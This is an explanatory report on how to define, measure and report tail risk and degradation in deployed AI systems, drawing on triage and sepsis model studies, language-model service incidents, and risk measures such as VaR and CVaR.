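# Reporting Tail Risk and Degradation in Deployed AI Systems

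## What counts as a failure, and what can change after deployment?

Tail risk is the risk of rare outcomes that do great harm. The term comes from finance, where the "tail" is the far end of a distribution of losses. It also applies to deployed AI systems, where most errors do little harm but a few do a great deal, such as a hospital tool's advice to send a stroke patient home. Degradation is a worsening of a system's record over time. Its failures become more frequent, more severe, or both, and the average score that the developer published at release may not change in either case. People who study these problems borrow from reliability engineering, which counts breakdowns per hour or per mile, and from finance, which uses measures of bad outcomes such as value at risk, the loss that a stated share of cases does not exceed. Both approaches need a record of failures, so someone first has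 to decide what counts as a failure.

### Five failure rates for one model

Take a model that ranks patients in an emergency department by urgency, the task that hospitals call triage. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, compared two such models on 14,832 visits to a children's emergency department in Korea. Nurses there give every child a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). One model uses XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, and takes in structured fields such as age and vital signs. The other is a small language model that also takes in the nurse's written notes. How often each model fails depends on what counts as failing:

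| What counts as a failure | XGBoost model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong level | 30.6% | 41.4% |
| A level less urgent than the nurse's | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| A level 1–3 child placed in level 4 or 5 | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Wrong by two or more levels | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| A level 1–2 child placed in level 4 or 5 | 0.96% | 0.65% |

A failure is an outcome or action that breaks a stated requirement of the system, so which model is better depends on the requirement. The XGBoost model is clearly better at assigning the exact triage level, but the language model is better at keeping very sick children from ending up at the back of the queue, an error Lee and colleagues call strict under-triage (last row).

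The rows differ in severity, which is how much harm one failure does. Evaluators fix the severity scale before they see the data. They use it to assign each case a loss, which is zero for a success and larger for a more severe failure. Suppose an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and a strict under-triage has a loss of *w*. On Lee and colleagues' counts, the language model has the lower average loss only if *w* is above roughly 36, because it produces more false alarms (26.6% of children get too urgent a level, against 14.5%). Clinicians have to judge whether a missed emergency is 36 times as bad as an ordinary error, because test data cannot settle that question.

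Counting only severe failures doesn't avoid this problem. A rule that assigns level 3 to every child never produces a strict under-triage, but it is wrong 55% of the time.

The number of failures also depends on who decides the correct triage level. Lee and colleagues took the nurse's level as correct. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, which compared ChatGPT 4o, Grok 3 and nurses, used a physician's judgement instead. By that standard, the nurses' levels were wrong in 706 of 1,505 cases, though by two or more levels in only 27. The hospitals and urgency scales differ, so these figures can't be applied to Lee and colleagues' study. Still, some of the "failures" in any such table will be cases where the model was right and the reference was wrong.

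A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which is the amount of use over which one counts them (cases, miles, task-hours or tool calls). The rate depends on the choice of exposure. The XGBoost model's 143 strict under-triages are 0.96% of all visits, but 8.6% of the 1,669 visits by children who were actually at level 1 or 2. A parent of such a child would want the second figure.

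A failure rate can't be calculated without a record of exposure, such as miles driven, and raw counts can mislead badly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most such events, with 224, while Zoox had 58. But Zoox had the higher rate, at 0.593 events per thousand miles compared with 0.083 for Waymo.

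### What a reliability claim has to state

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim should hold.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with loose definitions of failure. One Finnish symptom checker in the review was "safe" for 97.6% of 877 patients, yet it matched the nurse's urgency level for 53.7% of them and gave too low an urgency for 17.2%. The evaluators' definition of "safe" included advice that was not urgent enough but that they considered still safe. Under-triage across the reviewed studies ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the study with the lowest figure counted only missed urgencies with a potential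 for harm. None of the studies used a formal scale of harm. A buyer therefore can't reliably rank the tools by their published rates, which partly reflect how each study defined failure.

Without the envelope, readers could mistake the 0.96% above for a general figure. It describes one specialist hospital, where nearly all the patients were under 18 and trained nurses typed in the information when patients arrived. It doesn't apply to an adult department, or to a phone app in which parents describe the symptoms themselves.

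Without evidence, a definition and an envelope are only a specification. The evidence has to come from the configuration in use. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence stays valid only while conditions remain materially unchanged, so a new prompt, model or tool requires retesting whatever it affects.

They also widen the definition of failure beyond wrong answers. A system fails if it takes an unauthorised action on the way to a correct result, but succeeds if it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The system as a whole has failed, although no single component looks broken. In the triage study, Lee and colleagues excluded outputs without a readable level from their error rates and reported them separately. These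 made up 0.01% of cases for the finished language model and 2.3% for the same model before its extra training. A hospital that has to deal with the blank field might well count them as failures.

### When the inputs or the right answers change

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's test data and the data it receives in use. In its simplest form, covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a winter virus may fill the waiting room with infants, but an infant with a given set of symptoms is as urgent as before.

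That alone can multiply the failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of common inputs and on 10% of rare ones. When rare inputs make up 1% of use, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199%.

When they make up 5% of use, it is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595%.

The failure rate can triple without any change to the model if rare inputs become more common. For example, if rare inputs rise from 1% to 5% of 100,000 cases, failures on them could rise from 100 to 500, while failures on common inputs fall from 99 to 95. If failures on rare inputs are also more harmful, with a loss of 20 each compared with 1 for other failures, total loss rises nearly fivefold.

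Concept shift is a change in the right answer for a given input. For example, the hospital might adopt a new guideline that moves fever in a very young infant from level 3 to level 2. The model would still give the same output for the same record as it did last month, but that output would now be wrong.

A change in the mix of inputs and a change in the correct answers can produce the same overall failure rate. In the earlier example, if rare inputs stay at 1% of use but a new guideline raises the failure rate on common inputs from 0.1% to 0.5%, the overall rate is again 0.595%. Someone who monitors only the overall rate can't tell whether the patients or the guideline changed, and the two problems need very different remedies. If the mix of patients changed, the hospital could send the rare cases to a nurse or train the model on more of them. After a guideline change, more training on the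 old records would reinforce the old answers.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how to separate the causes of a drop in performance. In one example, a model trained on West Virginia data to predict whether a person has a job was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They first train a second model to predict from the inputs alone which state a record comes from. Records that it cannot confidently assign to either state are the kind that both states share. On those shared records, they compare the first model's error under West Virginia outcomes with its error under Maryland outcomes. The inputs are alike, so the difference measures concept shift. The rest of the drop comes from differences in the inputs. Part of it arises because Maryland has more of the people for whom the model's predictions were already poor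 in West Virginia, and part because Maryland has kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data.

Cai and colleagues suggest a repair for each cause. If familiar hard cases have become more common, they suggest reweighting the old data to resemble the new population and refitting the model. If the cases are unfamiliar, they suggest collecting examples of them. For concept shift, they suggest labeling new data or finding additional inputs that restore a stable relation between inputs and outcomes. Their method needs correct answers for some of the new cases, which a hospital may not have for weeks.

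Concept shift is generally the harder of the two to repair, and it may also be more damaging. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites 2024 work by Liu and colleagues, who found that concept shift was the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of real examples.

### When the system itself changes

Sometimes somebody alters the system while the patients and the guideline stay the same. This is common with language models because the model is only one part of the service, which also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text), default settings, tools and servers.

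Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant in spring 2026 to three such changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and added a line to the system prompt to limit the length of replies. The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line.

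Server faults can do the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to misconfigured servers. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The overall failure rate rises with the share of requests sent to bad servers, just as it rises with the share of rare, hard inputs. New training data would not have fixed this fault. Anthropic repaired the routing and promised continuous quality tests on the live service.

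A hospital that rents its model from such a company may never learn that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the name deepseek-chat has referred to a succession of different models, so a model can change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each assigned to the first word or word fragment of its output. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. Some of these output changes may have been improvements, but the customers' earlier test results no longer described what they were using.

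The usual proposal, which *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) makes in detail, is for customers to test each update as they would any other software change. *RADE* (2026) recommends using two sets of test cases, a permanent one and a fresh one that reflects current use. It also recommends measuring the share of requests for which the old and new versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering or handing over to a person. A value above zero only shows that there are requests somebody should inspect. The measure also needs a baseline, since a language model can respond differently to the same request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites measurements by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the same version gave inconsistent results 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

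### Why a fixed test set gives so little information about use

The model with the rare inputs would keep scoring 99.8% on its original test set even if the mix of patients changed, because the mix in the test set would stay the same. A score on a fixed test set is an average over cases that somebody chose, so it depends heavily on which cases they chose.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases. For cases with a single correct level of urgency, the tool's responses were right 93.0% of the time when the case was semi-urgent and 48.4% of the time when it was an emergency. Its accuracy across all 480 responses to those cases was 66%. If 70% of the cases had been semi-urgent, 20% urgent and 5% at each extreme, its accuracy would have been about 85%, but it would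 still have missed more than half of the emergencies.

Even the 52% figure for emergencies depends on which cases were chosen, since they came from only two clinical scenarios, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, and the tool under-triaged none of the 128 responses. Pooling the two groups lowers the share of under-triaged emergencies to 17%. Neither number is an estimate of how often real users with emergencies get bad advice, because nobody chose the cases to match the emergencies that users bring.

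*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89.11%, which should be interpreted with the same care. Half of its 50 written cases needed immediate emergency care, so a rule that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%, even though it would be wrong for nearly every patient in an ordinary clinic.

The format of the question also matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the tool pick one of four letters. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to their study, reports that a more natural exchange raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and that the models it tested then triaged the diabetic emergency correctly every time. Patients do not ask multiple-choice questions, so the statement of the envelope should describe the test format as well as the patients.

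## How much do AI systems degrade in use?

AI systems do not all degrade at the same rate. In one detailed hospital study from 2026, four unaltered models got slowly worse over 18 to 24 months, and in most of them the predicted risks became unreliable before the ranking of patients by risk did. Language-model services follow a different pattern, in which a company's change makes the service worse within a day and a repair restores it. Some of the best-known figures also mix real decline with differences in how researchers counted failures.

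### Do models get worse with age?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) used historical data to simulate deployment. Their 32 datasets covered waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 shares, and the weather in Basel. They trained four standard kinds of model (ridge regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network) on each dataset, giving 128 model-dataset pairs.

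They ran 20,000 trials for each pair. In each trial they picked a random date, trained the model on the previous year's data, and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They divided the model's mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means that the error has doubled.

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the pairs, but they don't state how large a rise they counted as degradation. In a separate analysis of two datasets, they call a model accurate while the ratio stays below 2, but they don't apply that limit to the 91%. The 91% could therefore include many small rises and doesn't mean that 91% of models became unfit for use.

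Their individual cases are more useful to a user. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate. In other cases, the median error stayed fairly low while the gap between the best and worst quarters of the trials widened. Someone who tracked only the median would have missed the wider gap, even though the worst errors matter most for tail risk.

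The "aging" that Vela and colleagues measure is the combined effect of covariate shift and concept shift, which their study doesn't separate. A fixed model's expected error can change only if the inputs change or the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Vela and colleagues argue that aging is separate from changes in the data, partly because they chose datasets without abrupt jumps in the quantity to be predicted, but gradual changes can also increase error. For example, a random forest can't predict a share price above the highest one in its training data, so a rising market is enough to increase its error. The study excludes changes to the system by design. Its results show that two models can respond very differently to the same change in the data, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

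Later work on language models fits that last point. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* compared ways of training small models to find neck fractures in radiology reports. It trained the models on reports from 2017 and tested them in 90-day windows from 2018 to 2022. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of fractures found with the share of flagged reports that describe one. With standard training, a model with about 1 billion parameters averaged 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.100 between windows. A different training method raised the average to 0.750 and reduced the deviation to 0.084. A model with about 4 billion parameters scored higher and varied less under both methods. Patients' ages, the frequency of fractures and the wording of reports all changed over the period, so the variation again combines several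 kinds of shift. These averages don't show whether the models declined steadily or fluctuated.

### Four hospital systems over 18 to 24 months

Both of those studies replayed old data, but *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems that clinicians were using, all within one large healthcare organisation. System A predicts transfer to intensive care, System B predicts sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Nobody retrained the models or changed their alert thresholds during the study.

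Kopanitsa measured each system's area under the curve (AUC) and calibration. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should go on to have the outcome. The calibration slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

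| System | AUC before deployment | AUC in months 0–5 | AUC from month 6 | Slope before deployment | Slope in months 0–5 | Slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D (scans) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

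In the first six months, the ranking of patients hardly changed in Systems A and B, but calibration worsened. The later loss of calibration was large enough to affect care. System A had a calibration intercept of −0.36 from month 6, meaning it overestimated risk. If the slope and intercept describe one line on the log-odds scale, about 65% of patients given an 80% risk went to intensive care, as did about 8% of those given a 5% risk. A ward that calls a doctor when predicted risk exceeds a fixed level would call for the wrong number of patients, even though the AUC still looked acceptable.

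Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails first and AUC later. System D doesn't fit this well, since its AUC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months and eventually fell the most of the four systems.

Part of the early drop may reflect selection rather than degradation. The hospital deployed only systems that had met its acceptance criteria, and a system that passes a test partly by luck will tend to do worse the next time. Selection can't easily explain why all four systems kept declining after month 6.

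Calibration most likely declined because the inputs changed, though the patients changed little. The decline was associated much more closely with missing and late data than with patients' demographics. In Systems A and B, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished staff notes. The model therefore received a less complete record for the same patient. But each system supplied at most 24 monthly observations, and several of these measures may have been correlated with each other, so the regressions can't establish the cause or rule out concept shift.

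This study doesn't name the systems and covers only one site, which limits how far its results generalise, but calibration drift is an old problem in medicine. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites earlier evidence of drift in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death soon after heart surgery, and attributes it to changing demographics. It also points out that if an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the alert looks like a false alarm, which makes the model appear less accurate than it is.

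### The sepsis model that did worse than its developer reported

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially below what Epic had reported. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases in that study, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

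The gap between Epic's result and Michigan's reflects differences in both the patients and the definition of sepsis, so it isn't clear evidence of decay. Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, reported that Epic had built the model on data from 2013 to 2015, while the Michigan patients came from 2018 and 2019. The hospital was different too. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered imprecise. The same patient could therefore count as having sepsis under one definition but not the other. The study can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap, or whether the model had ever worked better at Michigan.

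In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the university described a later comparison between hospitals, which found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison of the two versions of Epic's model, using 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Each health system had switched to the second version after tuning it on local records, and kept the first running silently in the background. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92. Both versions scored the same patients, so the improvement comes from the change of version. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations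 used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

The first version's AUC differed by 0.19 between the best and worst sites, while the largest fall over time in Kopanitsa's table is 0.07. If a hospital buys such a model, its differences from the hospitals in the developer's tests may therefore reduce the model's performance more than the passage of time does.

The second version's results also depend on which patients are included. Epic advises hospitals to discard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alert threshold was set to catch 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all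 sepsis cases at Michigan.

The unit of exposure matters just as much. The model updates its score throughout a hospital stay, but most evaluations use only the highest score before sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version's AUC on 31,951 hospital stays was 0.86 when each patient was counted once and 0.62 when every prediction was counted. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% with the first method and 4% with the second. A hospital that changed its counting method between two annual reports could therefore show a large drop or rise in performance when the model's performance had not changed.

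### Faults in language-model services

Evidence about commercial language models comes mostly from the companies that run them, and it concerns changes to the system itself. Anthropic's September 2025 account describes three overlapping faults. One of them, a routing fault that began on August 5, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users soon complained, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the fault began, and deployed a fix on September 4.

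The size of that fault depends on whether one counts requests or users. It affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code (Anthropic's coding assistant) in that period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Because a user's follow-up requests were then likely to go to the same server, the failures were concentrated on some users, who had much worse service than the average suggests. The share of requests affected also varied by supplier, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service.

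A second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions, and the third sometimes made the model skip its most probable next word. Anthropic's regular evaluations caught none of the three before users complained, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also blamed both its reliance on noisy evaluations and the privacy rules that limit engineers' access to conversations.

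None of these figures is a failure rate, because a request that reached the wrong server may still have produced a good answer, and Anthropic doesn't report how often such requests produced bad ones. Early public statements can be even vaguer. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status notice that preceded the full account, described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage".

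The three changes that worsened Claude Code in spring 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, by the dates in Anthropic's account. The account does not give the share of requests affected by any of them. The longest was the reduction in default reasoning, which Anthropic made to shorten waits even though its own tests had shown slightly less capable answers. It reversed the decision after users objected, so this was largely a disagreement about what the product should do. The 15-day change was a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Engineers needed over a week to find its cause because an unrelated internal experiment and a display change made it hard to reproduce.

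Users can find some of the missing evidence in their own logs. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). She found that the assistant had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings broadly match the symptoms Anthropic described, but they cover changes in how the assistant worked and don't show how many more of its edits were wrong.

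When users reported that OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had got worse, the company assigned a team to investigate. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports no single major cause. The team found slightly weaker results on some older hardware, which it withdrew, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It also found that more sessions had become long enough for Codex to summarise and clear the conversation, and tests confirmed that accuracy fell with each summary. Users were also connecting more external tools. The decline they noticed could therefore have come partly from harder inputs and partly from the system.

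The investigation may have been incomplete. Fitch, a software developer, says OpenAI shipped a fault on October 1, 2025, that changed the settings available to programs launched by Codex. He says the fault was still there after the investigation, and that he reported it in January 2026. His is the only account of this fault in this report, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the faults that the companies have confirmed.

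### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

An earlier dispute shows how hard it can be to decide whether a change is a decline. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. The most famous result, from the paper's first version, was that GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

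*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical response, pointed out that every number in that test was prime. The critics tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, and this time the June version of GPT-4 was more accurate, because it nearly always answered "composite" while the March version nearly always answered "prime". They argued that both versions were guessing and only the guess had changed. They also objected to the coding test, which failed any answer that contained text besides code and never checked whether the code was correct.

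Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This deals with the complaint about the all-prime test, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 had lost an ability to test for primes. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, so they can be recognised from the last digit. The critics had removed all numbers with a factor below 30. The March version could therefore have done well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on the critics' without ever carrying out a full test.

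Much of the fall in accuracy came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. When instructed to reason step by step, it wrote an average of 638 characters in March but only about four in June, typically just the answer. Without that instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The critics concluded that the model's behaviour had changed and that the paper gave no evidence of lost capability.

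That distinction matters less for a failure record than for judging what the model could do with a better prompt. If a business has built a product around the March version's answers and the June version breaks it, the product fails more often, whatever the model can still do. The critics accepted that the two kinds of change can affect users in much the same way.

GPT-4 improved on questions that required it to combine several facts. *ChatLog* (2023) retested ChatGPT daily and monthly on questions from 21 benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts it found as below 5%. The fall on prime numbers was an extreme case and a poor guide to how much the service changed overall.

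### Only systems with outcome records can be studied

Long-term studies of accuracy can't include a system whose operator never records outcomes. Even recorded outcomes may arrive late. In the hospitals Kopanitsa studied, confirming outcomes took one to three days for System A and two to eight weeks for System C.

This selection can bias the evidence in either direction. Organisations that record outcomes may also maintain their systems well, so the published studies may understate degradation elsewhere. But Kopanitsa excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted, so that study may overstate how much well-maintained systems degrade. Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with missing records, although missing inputs were among the strongest warning signs in Kopanitsa's study.

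Company accounts are also selective, because users have to notice a fault and complain about it. Users can easily spot Thai characters in an English answer, but a slightly wrong drug dose in a fluent answer is much harder to notice, and they may never report it.

Records can also be incomplete within a single system. If a triage tool wrongly sends a patient home and the patient is later admitted to another hospital, the first hospital may never learn of the mistake. Its records would then omit some of the most harmful failures, and the tool's failure rate would look lower than it is.

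## Which measures capture severe failures as well as frequent ones?

Comparing two systems, or one system in two different years, requires summarizing even a complete record of failures in a few numbers. A system's failure rate and value at risk can both stay constant while its worst failures become twice as severe. Expected loss and conditional value at risk rise in that case, but calculating them requires assigning a number to the severity of each failure, and people can reasonably disagree about those numbers.

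### One record, before and after it gets worse

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases. Nothing goes wrong in 9,900 of them, so the loss for each is 0. The other 100 consist of 80 mild failures with a loss of 1 each, 15 serious failures with a loss of 10 each, and 5 catastrophic failures with a loss of 100 each. Over the next 10,000 cases, catastrophic failures rise to 10 and mild ones fall to 75.

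| Measure | First 10,000 cases | Next 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (loss of 1 or more) | 1% | 1% |
| Cases with a loss of 10 or more | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| Cases with a loss of 100 or more | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Expected loss | 0.073 | 0.1225 |
| VaR at 99% | 0 | 0 |
| VaR at 99.9% | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR at 99% | 7.3 | 12.25 |
| CVaR at 99.9% | 55 | 100 |

The expected loss, E[*L*], is the average loss over all cases. In the first period it is (80 × 1 + 15 × 10 + 5 × 100) / 10,000 = 0.073. The five catastrophic failures account for 500 of the 730 units of loss.

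An exceedance curve gives, for each level of loss *x*, the share of cases with a loss of at least *x*, P(*L* ≥ *x*). The top three rows of the table are points on that curve. The curve is the fullest of these summaries because a reader can use it to recover the number of failures at every level. The area under it is the expected loss, which here is 1 × 1% + 9 × 0.2% + 90 × 0.05% = 0.073.

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the loss that a share α of cases does not exceed:

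VaR(α) = the smallest *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ α.

Here 99% of cases have no loss, so VaR at 99% is 0. VaR at 99.9% is 10 in both periods, even though catastrophic failures doubled. It would still be 10 if each of the five worst cases had a loss of a million, because VaR depends on where the tail begins and not on the size of the losses beyond that point.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within that tail. At 99%, the tail is the worst 100 cases, which here include all the failures, so CVaR is 730 / 100 = 7.3. At 99.9%, the tail is the worst 10 cases, five with a loss of 100 and five with a loss of 10, so CVaR is 550 / 10 = 55.

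People often write CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR. That works when few cases have exactly the same loss, but it goes badly wrong here. VaR at 99% is 0 and every case has a loss of at least 0, so this formula gives 0.073, the ordinary mean. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, uses a version that handles ties:

CVaR(α) = the minimum over θ of θ + E[max(*L* − θ, 0)] / (1 − α).

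Setting θ to VaR gives the minimum, which at 99.9% in the first period is 10 + (5 × 90 / 10,000) / 0.001 = 55. AI failures usually fall into a few severity classes, so ties are normal. Using the simpler formula from a paper on share prices can then give a result a hundred times too small.

VaR can also favour the wrong system. A rival with 730 mild failures in 10,000 cases and nothing worse would have an expected loss of 0.073, the same as the first system's. VaR at 99% would be 1 for the rival and 0 for the first system, so a buyer who relied on VaR would choose the system with catastrophic failures. CVaR at 99% would be 1 for the rival and 7.3 for the first system, so it would favour the rival.

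When a hospital combines tools, the VaR of the combination can also exceed the sum of the tools' separate VaRs. Suppose two independent tools each fail on 0.6% of patients, with a loss of 100 each time. Each has a 99% VaR of 0. If the hospital uses both on every patient, at least one fails in about 1.2% of cases, and the combined VaR is 100. The CVaR of a combination is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs. Here it is about 100, while the tools' separate CVaRs of 60 add up to 120. VaR is easy to check, however, by counting how many later cases exceed it, as banks do.

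### Estimating an exceedance curve for a language model

A hospital can calculate its exceedance curve from its own records, but for a language model, someone has to choose which prompts to count over. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated exceedance probabilities for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured severity by answer length for all 12, because extremely long answers are expensive to generate. For the ten models with public weights, they also measured how repetitive each answer was.

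The researchers used a fixed procedure to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, which exactly defined the population of prompts. They then raised the severity threshold in steps. At each step they kept the prompts that had produced the most extreme answers, generated variations on them, and recorded what share passed the next threshold. Multiplying the shares gives the probability that a prompt passes the highest threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of three steps, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The estimate took as few as 200 queries.

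The estimates varied substantially with both the model and the procedure that generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see such answers. The prompts aren't a sample of what people type into chatbots, so an operator who wants to budget for runaway answers still needs logs of real use.

### Why CVaR needs a severity scale

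In the worked example, CVaR at 99% is exactly 100 times the expected loss in both periods. According to *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), CVaR equals the expected loss divided by the size of the tail whenever the share of cases with any loss is no larger than the tail. Only 1% of cases fail here, so the worst 1% contains every failure and CVaR at 99% is 0.073 / 0.01 = 7.3. The rise to 12.25 therefore carries the same information as the rise in expected loss from 0.073 to 0.1225.

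So a CVaR at 95% or 99%, the levels people usually borrow from finance, may add nothing for a reliable AI system. CVaR separates the worst failures from the rest only when the tail is smaller than the failure rate, as it is at 99.9% in the example. A tail that small leaves very few cases to average, which causes sampling problems.

If the only possible losses are 0 and 1, CVaR adds nothing at any level. Let *p* be the failure rate. When *p* is smaller than the tail share 1 − α, all the failures fit into the tail and the rest of it consists of successes, so the average loss there is *p* / (1 − α). When *p* is larger, the whole tail consists of failures and the average is 1. Therefore

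CVaR(α) = the smaller of 1 and *p* / (1 − α).

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that, among models that always give the same output for the same input, the one with the lowest failure rate also has the lowest CVaR, or ties for it. Holland extends the result to VaR and a wide family of other risk measures, so a more elaborate formula usually doesn't help.

For example, if any wrong triage level counts as a failure, both triage models from the Korean children's hospital have a 99% CVaR of 1, because each fails on far more than 1% of children. The measure then does not show the XGBoost model's clear lead. If only strict under-triage counts, the CVaRs are about 0.96 for XGBoost and 0.65 for the language model, which are the failure rates multiplied by 100.

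Systems that behave randomly are an exception. Zhai and colleagues imagine five models, each 90% accurate, no two of which fail on the same case. A system that picks one of them at random for each case is still 90% accurate, but no case has more than a 20% chance of failure. The CVaR over the worst 10% of cases therefore falls from 1 for a single model to 0.2.

The change still leaves a tenth of the answers wrong, but it spreads the risk so that no particular kind of case is certain to fail. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the user cares about. It is fairer if the cases are people who return repeatedly, but it doesn't help a patient who gets only one answer.

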